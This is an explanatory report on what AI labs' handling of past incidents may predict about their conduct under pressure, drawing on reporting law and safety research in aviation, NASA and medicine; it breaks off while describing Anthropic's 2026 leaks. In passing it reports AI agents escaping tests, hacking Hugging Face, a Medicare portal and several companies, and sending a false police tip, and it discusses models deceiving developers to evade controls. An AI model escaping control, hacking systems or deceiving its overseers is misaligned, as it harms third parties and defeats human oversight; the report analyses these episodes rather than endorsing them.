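# What AI Labs' Responses to Past Incidents Reveal About Their Conduct Under Pressure

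## Incidents, responses and what a record could predict

AI labs are companies that train large AI models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) are among the few that build the most capable ones. Since 2023 these companies have had a series of incidents, events in which a lab's model, systems or conduct caused harm or broke a limit the lab had set. Private data leaked, updates made chatbots worse, and in July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents (AI models that act on computers by themselves) escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A lab's incident response is what it does about such an event, from the first warning sign to the last repair, including whom it tells and when.

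These incidents were small compared with the disasters that lawmakers have in mind. California and New York both set the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. How a lab handled a small incident may not predict how it would handle a large one. A lab that promptly told its customers about a minor leak might not do so if the leak could ruin it, and a lab that was slow to tell them might act faster the next time.

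Regulators need to know whether a lab's record predicts its conduct, because they depend on the labs for much of their information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state power to check their claims. (One person credited on the report has since joined Anthropic, and another OpenAI.) A lab's past conduct is an obvious guide to how much checking it needs, and some officials already use it to predict future conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, cites other escapes as signs of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and seeks an injunction, a court order governing what the company does next. These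 are allegations, and plaintiffs choose episodes that help their case.

A hospital that builds a service on a lab's model has to plan for the model's failures, and would like to know whether it will hear about them from the lab or from the news. An employee who spots a warning sign has to guess whether managers will act on it, and what she would risk by reporting it outside the company. Outside evaluators, who test models or investigate failures with the lab's permission, can use the lab's record to decide what access to insist on before they endorse a finding.

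### The stages of a response

A response starts with detection, when a monitoring system flags a problem or an employee or victim notices one. The next step is escalation, which means passing the warning to someone with the authority to stop the activity. That person can contain the incident by shutting agents down, revoking passwords or restoring the previous version of a model. The lab then discloses the incident, first to the people affected and then to the public. Telling the authorities is also disclosure. The lab investigates and may publish a postmortem, a written account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. The last step is repair.

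Real responses often depart from this order. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script* that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI had put the investigation ahead of the notification. It later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

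A single figure for "delay" can also hide which stage failed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, most of which passed before Anthropic detected it. A stricter notification rule would have shortened the delay very little, but better monitoring might have shortened it a lot.

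In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for the later stages. As Hoefer describes them, a lab should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what its agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen its controls before it switches the system back on. The last step is probably the most burdensome, since the lab loses working time while its competitors carry on.

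Outsiders can't easily see how ready the labs are for an incident. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, collected labs' own accounts in a 2025 survey. OpenAI described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, said it had run at least one live emergency drill in the past year and could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. The Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

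Reporting is a separate activity from response, and people often run the two together. The distinction comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the labs' own industry body:

- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. It usually runs one way, from company to government.
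- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and threats among labs, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong.

A lab can handle one part of its response to an incident well and another badly. For example, it could file a complete and accurate report on the last day allowed without having stopped the leak it describes.

The distinction matters most for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Forum would leave most of these to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers would flood regulators with unimportant reports and discourage labs from sharing early warnings. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy institute, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses because the existing rules did not reliably reveal recent failures. The Forum speaks for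 the companies that would have to report, but its worry about candour is fair. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, would also help anyone suing the company. To address this, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to labs that report early and candidly. For forecasting, GovAI has the better case. Disasters are rare, so most of the evidence has to come from near misses, and voluntary sharing among labs keeps that evidence from customers and the public.

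### Eight questions to ask of an incident

Labs describe their incidents in different ways and at very different lengths. Asking the same questions of each makes them comparable.

1. Who detected it, the lab or outsiders? A lab that learns of its own incidents from victims can't act until a victim notices and gets in touch.
2. How long did the lab take from the first internal signal to containment? The clock starts with the first alert or worried message inside the company, even if nobody acted on it, and not when executives heard.
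3. Who had the authority to stop the activity, and did they use it?
4. How soon did the lab tell those affected?
5. How soon did it tell the public? It also matters whether the lab chose the moment or a journalist forced it. Google told the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test nearly two months afterwards, Fischer and Presta write, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.
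6. Did the first account survive later evidence? Early accounts are often incomplete, and honest people get things wrong in the first week. Corrections that all run in the company's favour, or that come only after someone else publishes, are more worrying.
7. What access did outside reviewers get? An outside review is an investigation by people the lab does not employ, and its worth depends on what they could see and which questions they could ask.
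8. Did the repair hold? The test is recurrence, a later incident of the same kind after the lab said it had fixed the cause. A quiet month or two proves little.

Some answers are more reliable than others. A victim knows when the lab's email arrived, and anyone can check the date of a blog post. But the evidence of when the lab first saw a sign of trouble, and when somebody decided to stop or carry on, is in its own logs and chat messages. Unless an outside reviewer or a court obtains those records, outsiders have only the lab's account. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, which would help here.

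### What a forecast assumes

Any prediction from this record assumes that the people in charge, their incentives and the rules they work under will stay the same, and that the next incident will resemble earlier ones, but each of these assumptions could be wrong.

People leave, and a response can depend heavily on who was on call and whether the chief executive listened to them. Incentives change too. Admitting to a small incident causes a lab some embarrassment and may earn it credit for openness, while admitting to a large one could bring lawsuits, lost customers and a halt to its most valuable project. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, which gives it more to lose from disclosing bad news and new legal reasons to disclose it.

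The weakest assumption may be that future incidents will resemble past ones. Many small incidents are reversible, because a lab can withdraw a bad update and restore the old model. It can't do that with a stolen model or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere, so a lab's skill at rollbacks is weak evidence of how it would cope when no rollback exists. Preparation might carry over better. The Frontier Model Forum states that organisations with rehearsed plans and tested escalation procedures respond better than those that build them under pressure, but it gives no data for this. The better evidence comes from older industries such as aviation.

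The sample also omits incidents that went unnoticed or that nobody chose to publish. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the labs' own announcements. There may be many more incidents that never became public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

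Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all labs are sound, meaning that they would handle a disaster well. Nine in ten sound labs also handle a small incident well, but so do seven in ten of the others, because small incidents are easy to handle. If a lab handles one small incident well, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to about 56% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)). If it handles the incident badly, the chance drops to 25% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3)). On these assumptions, a bad response is much more informative than a good one.

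Ten good responses in a row would push the figure above 90% if each were independent evidence, but they wouldn't be, because the same few people may have handled all ten and the public may never have heard of an eleventh incident. A good response should be stronger evidence when the safer or more open course loses the lab money, time, standing or control, because fewer unsound labs would choose it.

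### What the law requires in December 2026

A disclosure that the law compels reveals less about a lab's character than one it could have avoided. The main duties, as they stand in early December 2026, are these:

| Law | Status | Whom the lab must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
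| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Applies to labs that signed it | The relevant authorities | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |

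Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline.

The American deadlines apply only to a narrow set of incidents. The California and New York laws both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both require reports only of "critical safety incidents". Davis Polk, a law firm, lists four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results. The second is loss of control of a model, where this causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test of deception, to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind includes incidents that have not yet caused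 harm.

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. As far as state law goes, American labs therefore chose to disclose most of what they have disclosed about such escapes, which makes those disclosures better evidence about the labs. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

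The public would learn little even from the reports that SB 53 does require. Under the statute's text, which CounselStack reproduces, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether internal use of a model was involved. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised, so customers could not use it to compare labs.

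The California governor's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out recommendations to widen incident reporting and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are not yet law, but Governor Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

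The EU asks for more detail. Under the code of practice, a lab must give the authorities a timeline, the harm caused, the chain of events, its corrective actions and a root cause analysis, and keep the documents for at least five years. The weak point is again the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, and that the Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission says that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. GovAI notes that the EU rules also don't require an independent investigation.

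Employees can also report incidents to the authorities, but the two state laws differ in whether they protect those who do. SB 53, through a chapter of California's Labor Code, protects whistleblowers whose job at a frontier developer is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Other employees who discover the same danger must rely on general employment law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to Davis Polk.

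No US federal law clearly requires labs to report when their agents escape. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Congress could still override the reporting duties that states impose. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A Senate draft would also override them, while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described US reporting duties as largely a matter of state law.

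## What research on other industries shows

AI labs have had only a few years of incidents, and they legally have to report very few of them. Airlines are much easier to study because an accident that kills someone or wrecks an aircraft is hard to hide. Researchers can follow the same airlines for decades and look at what came before each accident. Similar records exist for rocket launches, drug approvals and liver transplants. Most of this research measures how often things go wrong, and much less of it examines whether companies tell the truth afterwards.

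### Finances, past accidents and future ones

The simplest reason to trust a company's record is that some companies are consistently better run than others. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found signs that an airline's safety also depends on its recent profits. She followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. Her model calculates an airline's expected number of accidents by multiplying its departures by an accident rate. That rate depends on the airline's operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because accidents are expensive and can themselves reduce profits. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, conditions in Alaska and general changes in safety over time.

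Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect is small, and the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The effect seemed strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, with no clear effect for the largest.

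She then compared each airline only with itself, which removes any lasting difference between well-run and badly run companies. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. The same airline tended to become less safe as its finances weakened, so its record from prosperous years would have slightly overstated its safety in lean ones.

Later studies complicate this. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, included profitability in a study of 310 US airlines and found no effect on accidents and incidents. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU, the chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal. If Madsen is right, airlines are most at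 risk when they are close to their target, because spending slightly less on safety might be enough to reach it. By the same logic, a lab that could just about make a launch date would be more tempted to cut safety work than one that had already missed it.

Haunschild and Sullivan were mainly interested in what airlines learn from their own accidents. They took 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997 from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They gave each event a diversity score, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of its causes that falls in each category. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

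Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes in the previous three years had fewer of them afterwards. When variety within each accident or incident was one standard deviation higher, airlines had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. When the researchers measured variety across an airline's different accidents instead, the difference was 1.66. They argue that an airline whose accidents all look like pilot error will blame the pilots, while one with a mixed set has to look for deeper causes. An airline executive told them that, within a year, one of the company's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on an aircraft's engines. The airline eventually traced both mistakes to a culture that put on-time departures first.

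Two of their secondary results are more useful for forecasting. Airlines whose earlier accidents were more severe later had more accidents and incidents, about 2.2 more per 100,000 departures for each point on a four-point severity scale, though this pattern reversed among airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Past failures with a given cause reduced later failures with the same cause only when each accident had a single cause.

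The 12 largest carriers were an exception to the main finding. They did not measurably benefit from the variety of their own accidents, and seemed to improve with the rest of the industry through new technology, regulation and other airlines' experience.

### Learning and forgetting

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from rocket launches. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which more than 400 failed. It found that an organisation's past failures improved its chance of a successful launch, while its past successes had no detectable effect. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from success, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

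Madsen and Desai measured each organisation against its own earlier performance, so this result doesn't mean that a company with past failures is safer than one without. They reject that reading in a passage reproduced in Winnipeg Agilist's blog post *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012). An organisation that goes from terrible to mediocre has learned a great deal, but a customer should still prefer one that was good all along.

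A more serious problem is that the standard statistical method finds learning in data that contain none, as *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows. The authors simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what came before. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts each failure from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. It indicated that past failures made future ones less likely, and the result was statistically significant.

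This is because the attempts after the third failure, up to and including the fourth, for example, are by definition a run of successes ending in a failure. The failure always comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so the regression estimates that successes make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate hasn't risen, so the regression offsets this by estimating that past failures make new ones less likely. A second flaw makes the standard significance tests much too likely to find an effect significant with data of this kind.

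The authors list the rocket study and the airline study among those that used similar methods. They don't claim to have refuted either, since the details differ. Their criticism seems most damaging to results based on counting past failures, such as Madsen and Desai's, and less damaging to the finding about varied causes.

When they then applied the standard method to liver transplants, random data showed "learning" about twice as strong as the real records did. With a corrected method and more than 111,000 US transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, on a base of just over 1%. Deaths among earlier patients had no predictive value. Among these studies, this analysis comes closest to a direct test of whether one failure predicts the next.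 The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a failure does predict another for a short time.

Organisations that learn from a serious error may later forget the lesson. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) built a theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters and tested it on 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. They argue that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation. The effect then weakens, other goals regain priority, and the company drifts towards its next error. Becker's Hospital Review, in *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, explains that after a serious drug error the companies ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. Then public attention moved on, early success at preventing a repeat gave them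 a false sense of security, and new products or cost cuts came to seem more urgent.

University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) extends this pattern to organisations "across all industries", which is more than data on NASA and drug companies can support. But if the pattern is at all common, the months after an incident are a bad time to judge a company, because that is when it is most careful. It would be better to judge it a year or two later, when people have stopped asking about the incident.

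### How a record misleads

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight hospital units, using a staff survey and error counts from a larger medical study. The better-led units had higher error rates. An observer who didn't know the rates then spent time in the units and ranked them by how openly staff could talk about mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates. Nurses who didn't fear their managers reported more mistakes, so the error rates seemed to depend more on how willing staff were to report mistakes than on how many they made.

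Eight units is a tiny sample, and nobody could count the mistakes that stayed hidden. But airline data show a similar problem on a larger scale. Rose warned that safety-conscious carriers may report a higher share of their incidents (hazardous events short of an accident). Among the largest carriers, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. International flights had a 35% higher risk of accidents than domestic ones, yet airlines reported only 1–5% of the incidents she would have expected. She thought this was at least partly due to under-reporting, since the regulator knew less about what happened abroad.

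So a low count of incidents could mean that a company is safe, that it isn't looking for problems, or that its staff are afraid to report them. Rose relied mainly on accidents because airlines can't easily hide them. Outsiders trying to judge an AI lab have few such events to count.

A safety record can also be accurate but measure the wrong risk. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel chaired by James Baker investigated the company's five US refineries and published its report in 2007. BP had tracked injuries to individual workers, such as falls, and its injury rates had been improving. The panel found that BP had mistaken this for evidence that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. That risk depends on other things, such as whether alarms work and whether anyone has inspected the pipes.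 Managers can count injuries every month, while years can pass between explosions, which may be why BP came to treat the injury rate as a measure of safety in general.

Near misses also give people false comfort. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, some of them NASA staff, to judge a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft to stay on schedule. Only the outcome differed between versions of the story. Participants judged the manager about as favourably when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and much less favourably when the mission failed. In another experiment, participants who knew of earlier near misses were more likely to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather.

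The near misses made people bolder than the evidence justified, although surviving a risk is some evidence that it was small, since a very dangerous choice would probably have ended badly. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the effect depends on what people notice. People became more careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they saw it as a disaster successfully avoided.

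Leaders can influence which of these readings prevails. Madsen and other researchers examined in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to Design World, they found that NASA was more likely to recognise a near miss when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. At other times, it tended to record the mission as a success. Whether an AI lab calls an event a near miss or a successful test of its safeguards may therefore give some indication of how it will treat the next one.

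### Conduct under pressure

*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, is a standard reference for the idea that organisations behave differently under threat. It proposes that a threatened organisation takes in less information, relying on what it already believes, and that control moves up to a few senior people. The organisation then falls back on what it has done before, a pattern called threat rigidity. This can work well if the threat is familiar, because the old response may be right, but it works badly when the situation is new.

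Staw and his colleagues built the theory of threat rigidity from existing research on individuals, groups and organisations, and much of the best evidence concerned individuals under stress. The theory is plausible but still needs testing on companies, and it seems to conflict with the research on learning. Desai argues that failure gives executives "a more open mindset", in the words of University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), while threat rigidity predicts a narrower one. Both could be true at different times, because managers may stick together and repeat what they know during a crisis, and look for new answers only once the immediate danger has passed. If so, a thoughtful postmortem written months later is weak evidence of how a lab behaved in the first hours of an incident.

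Pressure can also affect an organisation gradually, without any crisis. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA's engineers had seen O-ring erosion on earlier flights and had repeatedly judged it safe to fly. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept repeated warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed.

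In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing NASA's two shuttle disasters, Vaughan describes how engineers came to see recurring problems as safe. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and every mission produced anomalies, so one more didn't look alarming. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances nobody expected to see again. Others became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the problem didn't threaten the flight.

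On Vaughan's account, everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion, and nobody needed to hide anything for flights to continue. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, and each review passed on the conclusion that the erosion was acceptable. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for their budget and couldn't run tests to challenge that conclusion. The launch schedule also mattered for funding from Congress. NASA halted flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but kept flying with ambiguous ones because it didn't think it had time to investigate them thoroughly.

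The loss of the shuttle Columbia tested whether NASA's fixes after Challenger had lasted. In February 2003, after 87 successful flights since Challenger, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had been falling off shuttles for years. In 2002 a piece had struck one of Atlantis's booster rockets, but NASA did little to follow up because the mission had succeeded.

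The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had carried out many of the reforms recommended after Challenger. It had changed its launch reviews, recorded anomalies so that engineers could track trends, and brought astronauts into management. But it never fully carried out the most important structural reform, the presidential commission's call for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

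Other repairs worked for a while but did not last. NASA hired more safety staff, then cut them when its budget shrank. It handed more of the safety work to contractors, and its analysis of trends deteriorated. The International Space Station brought new deadlines. As successful flights accumulated, people again came to regard the shuttle as routine. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board's conclusion that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the Columbia accident as the foam. Before the board published its report, many people at NASA believed the agency had changed too much since Challenger for the two accidents to have anything in common.

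Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its report isn't independent confirmation of her theory. She also points out that we can't see in hindsight which accidents the post-Challenger reforms may have prevented. And two disasters at one agency can't show how often organisations accept repeated warning signs without a disaster following. The strongest evidence is the history of the safety office. NASA knew what the commission had recommended, but 17 years later it still had no safety office with that authority.

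Old habits returned even in NASA's response to Columbia. The board told NASA to change its culture, and NASA put the job out to contractors. It gave them about three weeks over Christmas to submit proposals, then extended the deadline by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan notes the irony that a report criticising deadline pressure had produced more of it.

### Can dangerous organisations be reliable?

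All this might suggest that serious accidents are only a matter of time. Researchers have argued about that since the 1980s.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that faults in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Good management can make them rarer but can't eliminate them.

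A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied how some organisations do dangerous work every day with remarkably few disasters. Their cases were US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such high-reliability organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff treat small failures as clues about the whole system, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, and prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them. They also let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank, and on a carrier's flight deck even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

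Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose US nuclear weapons, whose record seemed to support high-reliability theory because none had ever detonated by accident. But the archives contained a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The sabotage alarm that followed set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarm was a safety measure, and Sagan argued that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. He also found that the military often blamed individuals or played down the danger, which limited what it learned. He judged that, on balance,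 the evidence favoured Perrow.

La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could eliminate accidents. It had set out to explain how some organisations do so well, and decades without an accidental nuclear explosion still need explaining. Perrow's side answered that the Berkeley cases had unusual advantages, such as generous resources and constant practice, and that a carrier on exercise is easier to run safely than one at war.

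Neither theory is easy to prove wrong. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, defenders of high-reliability theory can say that it had stopped following the right habits. If a complex system runs safely for 40 years, Perrow's defenders can say that the accident is still to come. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, tries to connect the two theories by treating the reporting and repair of small incidents as continuous improvement, but he models how this could work without testing whether it does. Both schools would expect the habits that Weick and Sutcliffe describe to reduce accidents, so they disagree less about management than they appear to. They differ over how much risk remains once an organisation has adopted those habits. A lab's past conduct can't settle that, because the answer also depends on what the lab is building.

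### What carries over to AI labs

Edmondson's finding should apply well to AI labs, because it requires only that people have some choice about what they report. OpenAI's reported admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times could reflect poor control, good detection or both. A lab that reports no such events may not be looking for them, so a regulator that ranked labs by how many incidents they disclosed would probably punish the most honest ones.

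The lesson from Texas City isn't specific to oil refining either. It is another reason not to infer much from a lab's skill at rollbacks, because a forecast about each risk should rest on evidence about that risk.

Normalization of deviance may apply even more strongly to AI than to the shuttle. Labs also sell experimental technology as a finished product, and their models produce so much odd behaviour that any one example is easy to dismiss. Vaughan's research suggests that a lab's response to an obvious emergency doesn't reliably predict how it will treat a recurring but ambiguous warning. The history of NASA's safety office suggests that outsiders can check a promised repair by asking who pays the safety team and whether it can stop a launch, then asking again two years later.

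The numerical findings about airlines should not be applied to AI labs. Haunschild and Sullivan could study learning because airlines had hundreds of events, flew similar aircraft for years, and had a federal agency that investigated what went wrong. AI labs replace their models within months, have few public incidents, and mostly investigate themselves. A lab may fix the cause of an incident in one model and then release a successor with a different weakness, so its lessons could go out of date much faster than an airline's.

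One explanation Rose gives for the weak link between profits and safety at the largest airlines is that federal inspectors watched them more closely, leaving less room to cut safety spending. AI labs have no equivalent inspectors. If she is right, money could affect safety more at a large AI lab than it did at a large airline, but nobody has the data to show it.

Research on high-reliability organisations probably applies least to AI labs. The organisations it studied, such as aircraft carriers, repeated well-understood tasks and trained for them constantly. A lab can copy their habits, for example by letting a junior engineer halt a training run, but its work keeps changing, so it can't yet have the experience that made those habits effective on a carrier. Threat rigidity theory suggests a similar limit on emergency drills. Rehearsing makes the practised response more automatic, which helps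 in an incident like the one rehearsed but could slow a lab down in one it has never imagined.

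## Leaks at OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI kept quiet about a theft of its secrets in 2023, while Anthropic admitted two leaks in March 2026 on the days they became public. This is weak evidence that Anthropic is more candid, because outsiders found both of its leaks first, so it didn't have OpenAI's choice of whether to tell the public.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement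 agency.

The New York Times first reported the theft on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the meeting. Its account, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relies on two anonymous sources. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, as the article discloses, but OpenAI does not dispute the theft in any of the replies quoted there.

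According to the two people, the executives saw no need to announce the theft publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

The second reason is weak. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports employees' obvious objection that if a private individual could get in, so could a foreign adversary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager whom OpenAI later dismissed, made a similar argument in a memo to the board. Because OpenAI didn't call the FBI, it also had to rely on its own judgement about who the hacker was.

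The first reason is better. Customers whose data was safe didn't need to do anything, and in 2023 there was little evidence that stolen AI designs could cause serious harm. Even in mid-2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful. But customers and officials were also relying on OpenAI to protect the more powerful models it planned to build, and the theft was evidence about whether it could. California's SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the same theft today, because the hacker didn't reach any model weights and nobody was hurt.

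When the story came out, Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. That doesn't show how the hacker got in or whether OpenAI had closed the gap.

### Anthropic's two leaks

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files from its website were open to anyone who knew how to request them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the files separately. Anthropic's web publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark these.

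Many of the files were leftover images and logos. One was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that hackers could use such models to outpace defenders. Other files gave details of an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

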